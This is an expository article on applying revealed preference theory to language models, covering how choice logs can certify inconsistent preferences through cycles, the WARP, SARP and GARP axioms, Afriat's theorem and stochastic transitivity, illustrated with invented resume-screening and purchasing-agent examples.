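# How many logged choices it takes to show that an AI system's preferences are inconsistent

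## What a choice log records and when it contradicts a ranking

Economists developed revealed preference theory to infer what shoppers prefer from what they pick. Researchers now also apply it to large language models, the text-generating AI systems that companies use to screen job applicants, compare products and grade other systems' answers. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, finds that so far the models can look rational in some narrow domains and fragile in others, and that the findings change with the prompt, the model and its version. Each of these findings is based on a choice log, a record of the menus the system was offered and the option it picked from each.

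In a short invented example, a firm gives a language model two resumes at a time, asks which candidate suits the job better, and logs the answers.

| Line | First resume | Second resume | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avery | Blake | Avery |
| 2 | Blake | Casey | Blake |
| 3 | Casey | Avery | Casey |

The model chose Avery over Blake, Blake over Casey, and Casey over Avery. The table alone doesn't show whether the model's preferences are inconsistent. The model may regard the candidates as equals and have named one of each pair only because the prompt required a name. It may also answer line 3 differently if asked again. A rule that always takes the first resume would produce exactly these lines too.

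### From picks to rankings

A menu is the set of options available in one choice. Each menu here holds two candidates, but other menus might hold ten options or, in a spending problem, everything a shopper can afford at given prices. A ranking orders all the options from best to worst and allows ties. We write x ≽ y when x ranks at least as high as y. The ranking is complete if, for any two options x and y, x ≽ y or y ≽ x. If both hold, the chooser is indifferent between them. If only x ≽ y holds, the chooser strictly prefers x, written x ≻ y. The ranking is transitive if x ≽ y and y ≽ z always imply x ≽ z.

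In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) use these definitions to test whether five language models can order moral violations by seriousness. They explain that if a model's preferences are complete and transitive, an analyst can assign every option a number so that higher-ranked options always get higher numbers. Without transitivity, no such numbers exist, and it becomes hard to argue that the model weighed the options against each other at all.

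Revealed preference links picks to rankings. When the model picks Avery from a menu that also holds Blake, the pick reveals a weak preference, meaning that the model ranks Avery at least as high as Blake. The pick reveals a strict preference, meaning that the model ranks Avery above Blake, only if we assume the model never ranks two options equally, if the prompt offered a tie option that the model didn't choose, or, in spending data, if the rejected basket cost less than the chosen one.

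On the strict reading, no ranking fits the log. Three candidates allow six rankings without ties. Line 1 rules out the three that put Blake above Avery. Of the rest, only the order Avery, Blake, Casey puts Blake above Casey, as line 2 requires. Line 3 requires Casey above Avery, which rules out that order too. The picks form a cycle, a chain of wins that returns to its starting point.

On the weak reading, the log shows no inconsistency, because a ranking that ties all three candidates explains every line. *A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Nishimura, Ok and Quah, 2013) makes the general point that a ranking can explain any set of choices if the analyst lets the chooser be indifferent among all alternatives and adds no requirement such as "more is better than less". Whether a log is rationalizable therefore depends on a stated assumption about ties. A log is rationalizable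 under that assumption if at least one complete and transitive ranking explains every line. A set of logged choices that no such ranking can explain is a certificate of inconsistency.

Real logs do contain cycles. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven models which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. GPT-OSS 20B, a small OpenAI model, selected the male athlete over the male executive and the male executive over the old woman, but strongly favored the old woman over the male athlete. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), in which models judged long written answers to questions, reports transitivity violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

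### What each line has to hold

The invented table would not serve as evidence, even with a thousand more lines. In *Choice and Market Design*, Alva and Doğan (2021) describe an instance of choice by the chosen alternative, the menu it was chosen from and the conditions at the time. If two instances have the same menu and conditions but different choices, they suspect that the description of the conditions is incomplete, either about the environment or about the chooser's internal state. For a language model, the missing detail could be, for example, an unlogged change in the prompt or a random draw inside the system.

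A choice log must record every permitted answer, including those that name no candidate, because a choice is no evidence about an option that was not offered. The hiring prompt in *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) ends with a choice of A, B or Tie. The one in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) allows "first", "second" or "ABSTAIN", the last for resumes that are equally qualified. The permitted answers can decide the result. In a resume audit with 1,240 pairs per model, *Beyond the Name* (2026) found that with a tie option, seven of nine models answered with a tie in at least 94% of pairs. When the prompt forced a choice, the models overwhelmingly chose the candidate in first position. If the log omitted the permitted answers, those forced choices would look like firm preferences.

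The log should also record the exact prompt, including the order of the options. The direction of order bias varies, so nobody can correct for it afterwards by assuming that models favour the first option. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, compared resumes of known strength and found that all four of their models picked the stronger resume more often when it came second, 58% more often for Nemotron-3-Ultra. That model and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were more likely to pick the weaker resume than the stronger one when the weaker one came second. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that when models judged pairs of summaries under forced choice, swapping the order flipped the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model. The usual precaution is to ask every question in both orders, as *Sparks of Rationality* (2026)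 does in its test of completeness. This would add three lines to the invented log, which would immediately expose a rule of always taking the first option.

The model identifier should be the full technical name with the date of the query, because the model behind a product name can change. Wasson and colleagues do this well, listing names such as "Grok-4-1-fast-non-reasoning" and giving the period of their queries as 26 January to 18 April 2026. They also report the sampling settings. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word, and then draws one. The temperature setting controls how closely the draw follows those probabilities. A separate setting controls whether the model may reason at length before it answers, which can change its conclusion. Repeated calls are still needed at temperature zero, which in principle makes the model pick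 the most likely token every time. Roy and colleagues used temperature zero and still made 20 calls per resume to allow for variation between calls.

Analysts may be tempted to delete refusals from a choice log. Chawla and colleagues note that models often decline to choose in difficult ethical cases or say they are picking at random. Deleting these entries loses menus that might have completed a cycle, while repeating the question until the model chooses records a preference where there may have been none. A refusal may reflect a tie between the options, but it may also reflect an inability to compare them (a failure of completeness) or a safety rule that has little to do with either. In hiring, taking nobody can also be a real option, and Alva and Doğan treat it as one.

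Business logs also need a field for the rules and permissions in force at the time of each choice. Roy and colleagues want screening records to include this so that a reader can tell an assessment of the evidence from an authorized exception. Suppose a manager waived a language requirement just before line 3. Casey would then have won because of the waiver, and the apparent cycle would not be evidence about the ranking behind lines 1 and 2.

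### Why a clean log proves less

Adding more choices to a log cannot remove a contradiction. If no ranking explains lines 1 to 3, no ranking explains a thousand-line log that includes them. A log that has been consistent so far can still become inconsistent, because the choice from the next menu may complete a cycle.

Some logs cannot contain a contradiction. *LFQA-HP-1M* gives the simplest case, in which option B beats both A and C. No choice between A and C can then produce a cycle, so the triple does not test transitivity. A log also cannot contain a contradiction if it compares ten candidates by pairing each only with the next one on a list. Each of the nine lines introduces a new candidate, so some ranking fits any set of answers. A full test of the ten would cover all 45 pairs, which contain 120 triples.

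A log that could have contradicted a ranking can still fit one by luck. Asking once about each pair of three candidates gives eight possible sets of answers, six of which fit a ranking. A system that flips a fair coin for every answer therefore has a three in four chance of producing a log that fits a ranking, even though it has none.

Evidence of consistency is still useful. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a separate ranking for each of seven models on each of four topics, then used the rankings to predict choices left out of the fitting. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average and 88.9% in the worst case, which would be unlikely if the models' choices were mostly disordered. However, the rankings still failed to predict about one choice in eighteen, and an accuracy score alone cannot show whether those failures are stray errors or come from a stable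 cycle among a few options.

### When the same menu gets different answers

So far each menu has had one answer, but a language model may pick Avery over Blake seven times out of ten. The quantity of interest is then the choice probability P(x, y), the probability that the system picks x from a menu of x and y. With no ties or refusals, P(y, x) = 1 − P(x, y). Wasson and colleagues stress that such variation is not in itself irrational. They also avoided having to estimate P(x, y) from repeated answers, because their prompt asked for "1" or "2" and they read the model's probabilities for those two tokens from a single query. This method requires a model that answers without reasoning first and a provider that discloses the probabilities, which excluded Anthropic's Claude. When the method can't be used, researchers have to estimate P(x, y) by counting repeated answers, and those counts are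 subject to chance.

Someone who suspects that a coin favours heads might flip it ten times and call it biased only if at least nine flips come up heads. A fair coin does this with probability 11/1,024, or about 1%. This is the test's false alarm rate, the probability of wrongly finding an effect when there is none. Power is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size when it exists. This test has a power of 74% against a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, but only 15% against one that lands heads 70% of the time. Using 100 flips and a threshold of 62 heads keeps the false alarm rate at about 1% and raises the power against the 70% coin to roughly 97%.

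The same arithmetic applies to the invented log. Suppose the test is to call the model inconsistent if three lines form a cycle, and the model ranks Avery, Blake and Casey in that order but follows its ranking in only 70% of answers, each independent of the others. A cycle can run in either direction, so it appears with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Suppose instead that the model has a real cyclic tendency, picking Avery over Blake, Blake over Casey and Casey over Avery 70% of the time each. The probability of a cycle is then 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.37. With a 21% false alarm rate and 37% power, the test is poor, and three lines from such a model prove very little. If the 70% becomes 90%, the figures are 9% and 73%. The false alarms vanish only if the model always gives the same answer to the same menu, and then the three lines, read as strict preferences, are proof.

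### From shoppers to language models

The classical theory did not have to face this problem. Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938 with the weak axiom, which rules out contradictions between two choices. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended it to chains of any length with the strong axiom. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, point out that both men assumed an observer who sees the consumer's entire demand function, which gives what the consumer would buy at every combination of prices and income. No real log comes close to that. In 1967 Sydney Afriat started instead from a finite list of purchases and proved exactly when some utility function could explain it. Hal Varian made the result usable in 1982 with a complete proof, a fast algorithm and the condition's current name, the generalized axiom. Afriat and Varian still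 treated each purchase as a fixed fact. A shopper faces a given week's prices only once, but anyone can give a language model the same menu a thousand times.

Researchers differ over what a log must contain before it shows inconsistency. Some accept a single contradiction, which can take as few as two or three choices. Others treat varying answers as noise around one ranking, and they require enough repetitions of each menu to reject every such ranking at a stated false alarm rate. A third group allows the system to draw on several rankings and requires choice frequencies that no mixture of rankings could produce. A fourth group expects almost any chooser to contradict itself if the log is long enough, so they require a log that can be used to measure how large the inconsistency is.

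## The view that two or three choices are enough

Some researchers treat each logged choice as evidence of how the system ranks its options. If the system never ranks two options equally, each choice shows that it ranks the option it picked above all the others offered. Two or three choices that don't fit any single ranking are then enough to prove inconsistency, provided the system would make the same choices again.

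Two choices can be enough to show that a model's preferences are inconsistent. One never is, because a ranking that puts the chosen option first explains it. Suppose a hiring model picks Avery from a menu of Avery, Blake and Casey, and picks Blake from a menu of only Avery and Blake. The first choice implies that the model ranks Avery above Blake, and the second implies that it ranks Blake above Avery.

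If each choice is between a different pair of candidates, it takes at least three choices to produce a contradiction. For example, a system might choose Avery over Blake, Blake over Casey, and Casey over Avery. Two choices are not enough because two different pairs share at most one candidate, so some ranking always fits both choices.

These small certificates rule out many possible rankings. Ten candidates can be ranked without ties in 3,628,800 ways, and the three lines about Avery, Blake and Casey exclude all of them, wherever the other seven candidates are placed. The analyst doesn't have to judge who the best candidate is or have a formula for how the model weighs experience against education, and anyone can check the result by hand.

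A fourth question, which offers the model all three candidates at once, turns the three-line cycle into a contradiction between two lines. Picking Avery contradicts the model's choice of Casey over Avery, picking Blake contradicts its choice of Avery over Blake, and picking Casey contradicts its choice of Blake over Casey. Alva and Doğan prove more generally that when the menus include every pair and every triple of options, a chooser with no contradiction between two menus must have a transitive ranking.

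### Short cycles and long ones

Few logs contain every triple, but some contain every pair. Suppose a log records exactly one strict choice between each pair of options. If no ranking fits this log, some three of its options form a cycle.

A log that fits no ranking must contain a cycle, because any log without a cycle fits a ranking. In a log without a cycle, at least one option has never lost. If every option had lost, an analyst could move from any option to one that beat it, then to one that beat that one, and so on. With finitely many options, the analyst would eventually return to an earlier one, which would make a cycle. The analyst can therefore build a ranking by putting an unbeaten option at the top, deleting it from the log, and repeating with the rest.

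Suppose the shortest cycle in the log has four or more options, where a₁ beat a₂, a₂ beat a₃, and so on until aₖ beat a₁. The log must also compare a₁ with a₃. If a₃ won, then a₁, a₂ and a₃ form a cycle of three. If a₁ won, leaving out a₂ gives a cycle with one fewer option. Either way there is a cycle shorter than the shortest one, which is impossible, so the shortest cycle has three options.

The proof fails when the log omits pairs. Suppose a log has ten lines that compare ten candidates in a ring, each with the next and the tenth with the first. Only two of the 1,024 possible sets of answers fit no ranking, those in which every candidate beats the next one or every candidate loses to it. Showing either inconsistency takes all ten lines, because a ranking fits any nine of them, so a check that looked only at groups of three would find nothing.

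An analyst who can still question the system can shorten a long cycle by asking for more choices. In the ring of ten, a choice between the first and sixth candidates leaves a cycle of six, whichever the system picks. A choice between two opposite candidates in that cycle shortens it to four, and one more such choice shortens it to three.

### Contradictions in spending

A logged purchase gives more information about preferences than a logged choice between two options, because the buyer passes over everything else the budget would have covered. For example, if a firm gives an AI purchasing agent 5 dollars a week for coffee and tea, each week's purchase shows which combination the agent chose over all the others it could have bought.

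| Week | Price of coffee | Price of tea | Boxes bought (coffee, tea) | Cost of this basket | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | (2, 1) | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | (1, 2) | 5 | 4 |

In week 1 the agent could have bought the basket (1, 2) for 4 dollars and added another box of tea with the fifth dollar, making (1, 3). It bought (2, 1) instead, so it ranks (2, 1) at least as high as (1, 3). If more is better, (1, 3) ranks above (1, 2), so (2, 1) does too. In week 2 the agent bought (1, 2) when (3, 1) cost the same 5 dollars, so by the same reasoning (1, 2) ranks above (2, 1). No ranking in which more is better can satisfy both conditions, so two purchases are enough for a certificate.

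In week t, the agent faces a list of prices pₜ and buys basket xₜ, and pₜ·xₛ is the cost of week s's basket at week t's prices. The agent reveals a preference for xₜ over xₛ if pₜ·xₜ ≥ pₜ·xₛ, which means it could have afforded xₛ when it bought xₜ. The preference is strict if pₜ·xₜ > pₜ·xₛ. The three standard axioms forbid different patterns of these comparisons.

| Axiom | Pattern it forbids | Does it accept baskets of exactly equal cost as ties? |
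|---|---|---|
| WARP (weak) | Two different baskets, each affordable when the agent bought the other | No |
| SARP (strong) | A chain of preferences of any length that leads from a basket through a different one and back | No |
| GARP (generalized) | A chain of any length that leads back to its start and includes a strict preference | Yes |

These definitions follow *A Note on Testing Axioms of Revealed Preference* (Talla Nobibon, Smeulders and Spieksma). Some authors use the name WARP for a two-purchase rule that accepts ties, which others call WGARP. *The Combinatorial World (of Auctions) According to GARP* (Boodaghians and Vetta, 2015) arranges the rules that accept ties on one scale. For any whole number k, its axiom forbids contradictions among up to k + 1 purchases. Setting k to 1 gives the two-purchase rule, and letting k grow without limit gives GARP.

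Whether two choices are inconsistent can depend on how the test treats ties. Suppose coffee and tea each cost 1 dollar in two successive weeks, and an agent buys two coffees and one tea in the first week, then one coffee and two teas in the second. Each basket costs 3 dollars in both weeks. These choices violate WARP and SARP but satisfy GARP, which allows an agent to rank the two baskets equally and buy either.

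Some auctions already reject a bid because of a single contradiction. Boodaghians and Vetta describe a rule, proposed by Ausubel, Cramton and Milgrom, that is now standard in one of the two main auction formats for selling radio spectrum. A bidder may move from one bundle of licences to another only if the price of the old bundle has risen by at least as much as the price of the new one. The purchasing agent would break this rule, because it switched baskets between the two weeks even though its old basket had fallen from 5 dollars to 4 and its new one had risen from 4 to 5. The auction would refuse the bid after these two choices, however consistent the bidder had been in other rounds. But Cramton himself has recommended weakening the rule, partly because bidders often revise their valuations during an auction. An AI agent may also revise its valuations if it receives new information between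 two purchases.

### What Afriat proved

Passing GARP would mean little if an inconsistent buyer could pass it too. Afriat's theorem closes this gap for a finite list of purchases. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state it as the equivalence of four conditions:

1. Some ranking explains every purchase, and it is locally non-satiated, which means that arbitrarily close to any basket there is a better one.
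2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each per purchase, such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of purchases s and t.
4. A continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function explains every purchase.

In the third condition, uₜ is the utility of basket t and λₜ is the value of an extra dollar in week t. The inequality limits how good basket s can be. If basket s would have cost 2 dollars more than basket t in week t, its utility can be higher by at most the value of 2 dollars. If it would have cost a dollar less, its utility must be lower by at least the value of a dollar, because otherwise the agent would have done better to buy basket s and keep the dollar.

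In each of the coffee and tea purchases, the other basket would have cost 1 dollar less than the one the agent bought, so the inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −λ₁ − λ₂, which is impossible because λ₁ and λ₂ are both positive.

Suppose instead that the agent had bought more of the cheaper product each week, (1, 3) in week 1 and (3, 1) in week 2. Each basket costs 5 dollars in the week the agent buys it and would have cost 7 in the other week. The inequalities become u₂ ≤ u₁ + 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 2λ₂, which hold when both utilities are 0 and both λs are 1. Afriat's method builds a utility function from these numbers. For each week, it calculates a basket's extra cost over the one the agent bought, at that week's prices, then multiplies it by λₜ and adds uₜ. The basket's utility is the smallest of the results. For c boxes of coffee and t boxes of tea, this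 is the smaller of 2c + t − 5 and c + 2t − 5. Both purchases score 0. Any basket the agent could afford in week 1 makes the first expression 0 or less, and any basket it could afford in week 2 makes the second 0 or less, so no affordable basket scores higher than the one it bought.

Proving that GARP is necessary is easier than proving that it is sufficient. If a strictly increasing utility function explains the purchases, utility never rises along a chain of revealed preferences and falls at each strict link, so a chain with a strict link cannot return to the purchase where it started. The proof of sufficiency shows that suitable numbers uₜ and λₜ exist whenever GARP holds. Dziewulski and colleagues construct them one purchase at a time, starting with the purchases that no other purchase strictly outranks.

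The first condition implies the fourth, which also limits what a log can reveal. If any locally non-satiated ranking fits a finite list of purchases, so does one that has no sudden jumps and does not favour extreme baskets over mixed ones. The purchases therefore cannot confirm an analyst's suspicion that an agent's ranking has either feature.

### Running the test

The standard test has three steps. First, for every pair of purchases, the analyst records that xₜ leads to xₛ if the agent could have afforded xₛ when it bought xₜ. Second, the analyst extends this relation through chains, so that if xₜ leads to xᵣ and xᵣ leads to xₛ, then xₜ leads to xₛ. Third, the analyst looks for a strict reversal, which is a pair in which xₜ leads to xₛ but xₜ would have cost less than xₛ when the agent bought xₛ.

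A three-product example shows why the second step matters. The agent now has 2 dollars a week and buys one box of coffee in week 1, one of tea in week 2 and one of cocoa in week 3.

| Week | Price of coffee | Price of tea | Price of cocoa | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Coffee |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Tea |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Cocoa |

In week 1 the agent bought coffee when it could have afforded tea but not cocoa. In week 2 it bought tea when it could have afforded cocoa but not coffee, and in week 3 it bought cocoa when it could have afforded coffee but not tea. In the first step, the analyst therefore records that coffee is revealed preferred to tea, tea to cocoa, and cocoa to coffee. No two purchases contradict each other, so the log satisfies WARP. In the second step, the analyst adds that coffee is revealed preferred to cocoa by way of tea. In the third step, the analyst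 finds that the agent paid 2 dollars for cocoa in week 3, when coffee cost 1 dollar. This strictly reverses the preference added in the second step, so the log fails GARP.

For T purchases, the first step takes about T² comparisons. The second step usually uses Warshall's algorithm, which tries every purchase as a link between every pair of others and takes about T³ operations. For a thousand purchases that is about a billion operations, which a modern computer can easily handle. Talla Nobibon and colleagues reduce the total to about T². Their method sorts the purchases into groups in which a chain leads from each member to every other, then looks for a strict preference inside a group, which exists exactly when the log fails GARP. They also prove that no method can use fewer than about T log T operations in general.

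The same procedure works for picks from menus. Each pick links the chosen option to every other option on its menu, and if preferences are strict, any cycle proves that the picks are inconsistent. The procedure finds the ring of ten as easily as a cycle of three.

### When two purchases cannot show the problem

The coffee, tea and cocoa example could not exist with two goods. Rose proved in 1958 that with two goods any violation of SARP includes a violation of WARP, and Banerjee and Murphy proved the corresponding result for GARP in 2006. So if a two-good log contains a contradiction, two of its purchases contradict each other. In 1960 Gale constructed a case with three goods that satisfies WARP but violates SARP.

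Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock, in *Transitivity of preferences*, found the exact condition on prices and budgets under which the shorter check is enough. The condition uses each week's prices divided by that week's budget, so that every budget equals 1. For any three weeks, some weighted average of two of the price lists must be at or above the third list for every good, or at or below it for every good. This condition removes cycles of three. Suppose, for example, that week 1's prices are at or below an average of the prices in weeks 2 and 3, and that x₁ leads to x₂, x₂ to x₃ and x₃ to x₁. The basket x₃ costs at most 1 in week 2 and exactly 1 in week 3, so it costs at most 1 at the average prices and therefore at most 1 in week 1. The agent could have bought x₃ in week 1, so x₁ also leads directly to x₃. Since x₃ leads to x₁, those two purchases violate WARP.

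With two goods, any three price lists meet the condition. The price lists in the coffee, tea and cocoa example do not, because each week one product is more expensive than in both other weeks and another is cheaper than in both. Real budgets often meet the condition. Cherchye and colleagues examined a Spanish survey with eight observations of 15 goods for each of 1,585 households, and the condition held for 69% of them. For those households, checking WARP gives the same result as checking SARP. In British data with 25 yearly budgets for three product groups, only 2.39% of the triples of years failed the condition.

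These figures give little guidance for an AI system that faces new budgets. Cherchye and colleagues show that adding one budget can turn a log that needed only the pairwise check into one whose only contradiction runs through every purchase. In 1953 Samuelson asked whether it is enough to rule out cycles up to some fixed length. Peters and Wakker (1996) completed the answer in *Cycle-preserving extension of demand functions to new commodities*. A length of two is enough with two goods, but no fixed length is enough with three or more, because some inconsistent buyers have only cycles longer than any given limit. Heufer (2014) later gave a different, geometric proof. Two or three choices can therefore be enough to prove inconsistency, but there is no guarantee that an inconsistent system's log will contain a contradiction that short.

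Adding goods also makes more patterns of revealed preference possible, but it makes GARP violations rarer among random choices. Deb and Pai (2014), in *The geometry of revealed preference*, prove that if a log has at least as many goods as purchases, every pattern of revealed preferences can arise from some set of prices and baskets. In their construction, only one good has a noticeable price each week, and it is a different good each time. The cost of any other basket that week then depends almost entirely on how much of that good it contains, so the designer can choose which baskets are affordable. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) shows that, for a fixed number of purchases, the share of all possible ways of dividing the budgets that violate GARP shrinks exponentially as the number of goods grows. This holds for cycles of every length. A test designer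 who adds goods to make long cycles possible must therefore add budgets too, or the test will rarely catch even an agent that spends at random.

### The objection that the system is indifferent

All of this assumes that some preferences are strict, but a defender of the system can deny that any are. Dziewulski and colleagues accept that a constant utility function explains every possible list of purchases, just as a three-way tie explained the picks among Avery, Blake and Casey.

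For purchases, the usual reply is based on the unspent budget. An agent that ranks all baskets equally does not care about getting more, and few people would accept that description of a purchasing agent. If the agent prefers more to less, the dollar it could have saved in the coffee and tea example makes its weak preference strict.

The reply fails if the spare money cannot buy anything. Dziewulski and colleagues give an example in which goods come only in whole units. At prices of 3 and 2, a consumer buys one unit of the first good, and at prices of 2 and 3, one unit of the second. Each time the other good was a dollar cheaper, so the purchases violate GARP. But the spare dollar would not have bought another unit of either good, and a consumer who cares only about the total number of units could make both purchases. In the coffee and tea example, the spare dollar was enough to buy another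 box, so that certificate still holds even though the agent buys only whole boxes.

Polisson and Quah showed in 2013 how to make the test work when goods come only in whole units. If the consumer can also spend money on some other good that it values and can buy in any amount, wasting a dollar always leaves it worse off, and a violation of GARP again rules out maximization. The log doesn't need to record that other good. The prompt in a test of an AI agent should therefore say what happens to leftover money, because a spare dollar matters to the agent if it can go towards something the firm has told the agent to value, but may not matter if unspent money disappears.

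Exact ties in cost are easier to avoid. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes drawing prices at random from a continuous range when testing language models, and proves that if the model spends its whole budget each time, two baskets will practically never cost the same. Every revealed preference in such a log is strict, so the log satisfies either both SARP and GARP or neither.

Choices from menus have no prices, so the analyst has to add a substitute. One method is to charge a small premium for each trade. Suppose an agent pays a dollar to trade tea for coffee, another dollar to trade the coffee for cocoa, and a third to trade the cocoa for tea. It ends up with the tea it started with and 3 dollars less. An indifferent agent that valued money would have refused the first trade. Economists call such a series of trades a money pump, and Andrews cites Chadwick and colleagues (2025),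 who found that language models' intransitive preferences can be exploited this way.

The other method is to improve the rejected option slightly. Suppose the model picked Avery over Blake and Blake over Casey, and the analyst now offers Casey against an Avery who asks for 500 dollars less in salary but is otherwise identical. If the model still picks Casey, a tie among the three no longer explains the log. Casey ranks at least as high as the cheaper Avery, who ranks above the original Avery, who ranks at least as high as Blake, who ranks at least as high as Casey. Casey would therefore have to rank above Casey, which is impossible. If the analyst improves the rejected option in both choices, two choices are enough. A model that picks Avery over a cheaper Blake, and Blake over a cheaper Avery, would have to rank each of them above the other.

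The strictness here depends on assuming that the model ranks the cheaper Avery above the original one. The log cannot establish this, because even an indifferent model might pick the cheaper Avery in a direct comparison. The analyst should therefore choose an improvement that nobody could reasonably call neutral. It should also be small, because if the model switches to Avery once Avery asks for 500 dollars less, the earlier picks may have been either ties or real preferences worth less than 500 dollars.

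A model that cannot compare two candidates may also stick with Avery against a slightly cheaper Blake and with Blake against a slightly cheaper Avery. No complete and transitive ranking fits those picks, so the certificate is valid. But a certificate proves only that at least one of the stated assumptions is false, and here the false one may be completeness rather than transitivity.

If the system can give longer answers, the analyst can ask it to list every option it finds acceptable. Richter studied logs of this kind in 1966. If Avery is on the list and Blake was available but is not, the log shows a strict preference for Avery over Blake. Dziewulski and colleagues set out Richter's congruence axiom, which forbids any cycle of preferences that includes a strict one. The lists satisfy this axiom if and only if there is a complete and transitive ranking under which each list contains exactly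 the best available options. The axiom applies to resumes as well as to baskets of goods.

### Logs that cannot produce a certificate

A firm might show its hiring model two new applicants for each of 500 openings. The log of those choices could not show that the model's preferences are inconsistent. Each of the 1,000 applicants appears in only one comparison, so whatever the model chooses, some ranking of the applicants fits all its choices.

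An analyst can use a simple count to tell when pairwise menus make a contradiction possible. If each option is drawn as a point and each compared pair as a line between two points, strict picks can form a cycle only if the lines form a closed loop. Among ten options, nine different pairs may avoid a loop, as they do when each option is compared only with the next on a list, but ten different pairs must contain one. A loop means that some answers would produce a contradiction, but it does not make one likely, as the ring of ten shows.

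Budgets can rule out contradictions in a similar way. Suppose prices stay the same while the agent's budget doubles from 5 dollars to 10, and it spends everything both times. The second basket would have cost 10 dollars in the first week, when the agent had only 5, so the first purchase doesn't show that the agent prefers the first basket to the second. These two purchases satisfy all three axioms, whatever the agent buys. More generally, two purchases cannot contradict each other if everything affordable in one week was also affordable in the other with money to spare.

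Designed experiments can have this weakness too. In a study of altruism, Andreoni and Miller (2002) gave subjects eight budgets to divide between themselves and another person. Deb and Pai point out that on some of those budgets no choice could violate WARP, so the largest number of violations a subject could commit was far below the theoretical maximum for eight choices. They also describe a design without this limit, in which the budget lines are tangents to a single arc and a subject who chooses near each point of contact violates WARP on every pair of budgets. Because such limits depend only on the menus, an analyst can check for them before the system makes any choices.

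### Why no further test of the same log would help

Andrews argues that if a log could have contradicted a ranking but did not, even a more ingenious analyst will not find an inconsistency that GARP missed. By Afriat's theorem, satisfying GARP is both necessary and sufficient for some utility function to explain every purchase in the log. A log that satisfies GARP must therefore also pass any other test that all utility maximizers pass.

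GARP is a complete test, so no better test of the same choices can overturn its result. A benchmark that checks only selected properties, such as cycles of three, would pass the ring of ten, and a better test of the same ten lines would then overturn that result. The analyst also needs no correct answers or human raters, because GARP uses only the model's responses to invented budgets, and those budgets are easy to generate in large numbers.

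The guarantee covers only the logged data and the standard the analyst chose. A log that satisfies GARP can still fail a stricter standard. For choices under uncertainty, Andrews discusses a standard that requires a single set of beliefs about what will happen as well as a single utility function. The ranking that explains the log may also be terrible, since a purchasing agent that consistently bought whatever harmed its owner most would satisfy GARP.

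Andrews also recommends giving the model one fixed role for each batch of questions, since it isn't clear that a model asked to act as an economist and then as a biologist should have the same preferences in both roles. He reports that Wen (2025) found that assigning such specialist roles substantially reduced compliance with GARP.

The best-known application of GARP to a language model used only tasks with two goods. Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in tasks about risk, time, social preferences and food, and that its choices came closer to full consistency than those of human subjects in comparable experiments. Rose and Banerjee and Murphy showed that with two goods, any contradiction appears between two choices, so the study could not have detected a model that is consistent over every pair of budgets and contradicts itself only over three or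 more. Detecting such a model takes at least three goods and budgets that fail the condition of Cherchye and colleagues, like those in the coffee, tea and cocoa example.

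## The view that varying answers are noise around one ranking

Suppose a hiring model ranks Avery above Blake and Blake above Casey, but each of its answers independently has only a 60% chance of following that ranking. One pass through the three pairs then produces a cycle with probability 0.24, by the same calculation as for the model that followed its ranking 70% of the time. For a model that tossed a fair coin for every answer, the probability would be 0.25, so an analyst can learn almost nothing from a single pass about which of the two models gave the answers.

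Researchers who treat varying answers as noise around one ranking conclude that a log needs repeated answers to the same menu, and that the analyst should test frequencies instead of counting cycles. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, show that a count of cycles can mislead. In their example, a chooser prefers the larger of any two numbers from 0 to 101, with a single exception. If the exception is that it prefers 0 to 2, its choices contain one cycle of three. If the exception is that it prefers 0 to 101, they contain 100 such cycles, because every number in between completes one. In a log with one answer per pair, a single stray answer could produce either count.

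Taking the majority of many answers helps only if the model leans one way. With 101 answers per pair, the 60% model's majorities form a cycle about 2% of the time. The coin-tossing model's majorities still form one 25% of the time, however many answers the analyst collects, because each majority is also a coin toss. Regenwetter and colleagues warn that false cycles are especially likely when people must choose between options they regard as equal. The analyst therefore has to show that each majority is too large to be due to chance.

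### From a ranking to choice frequencies

When choices are noisy, the usual definition of a preference comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), he counts x as preferred to y if the probability of choosing x over y, P(x, y), is greater than ½. Weak stochastic transitivity then requires that if P(x, y) ≥ ½ and P(y, z) ≥ ½, then P(x, z) ≥ ½. Haddenhorst, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2021), in *On testing transitivity in online preference learning*, note that this condition is necessary and sufficient for there to be a ranking that agrees with the majority choice in every pair. The size of the majority makes no difference, so a model that picks Avery over Blake 51% of the time satisfies the condition as well as one that always does.

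Strong stochastic transitivity does restrict the sizes. Under the same two conditions, P(x, z) must be at least as large as both P(x, y) and P(y, z). Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, gives an example from an experiment on snacks. The subjects as a group chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. These frequencies satisfy weak stochastic transitivity because all three majorities agree with the ranking KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks, but they violate the strong form because 61% is less than 84%.

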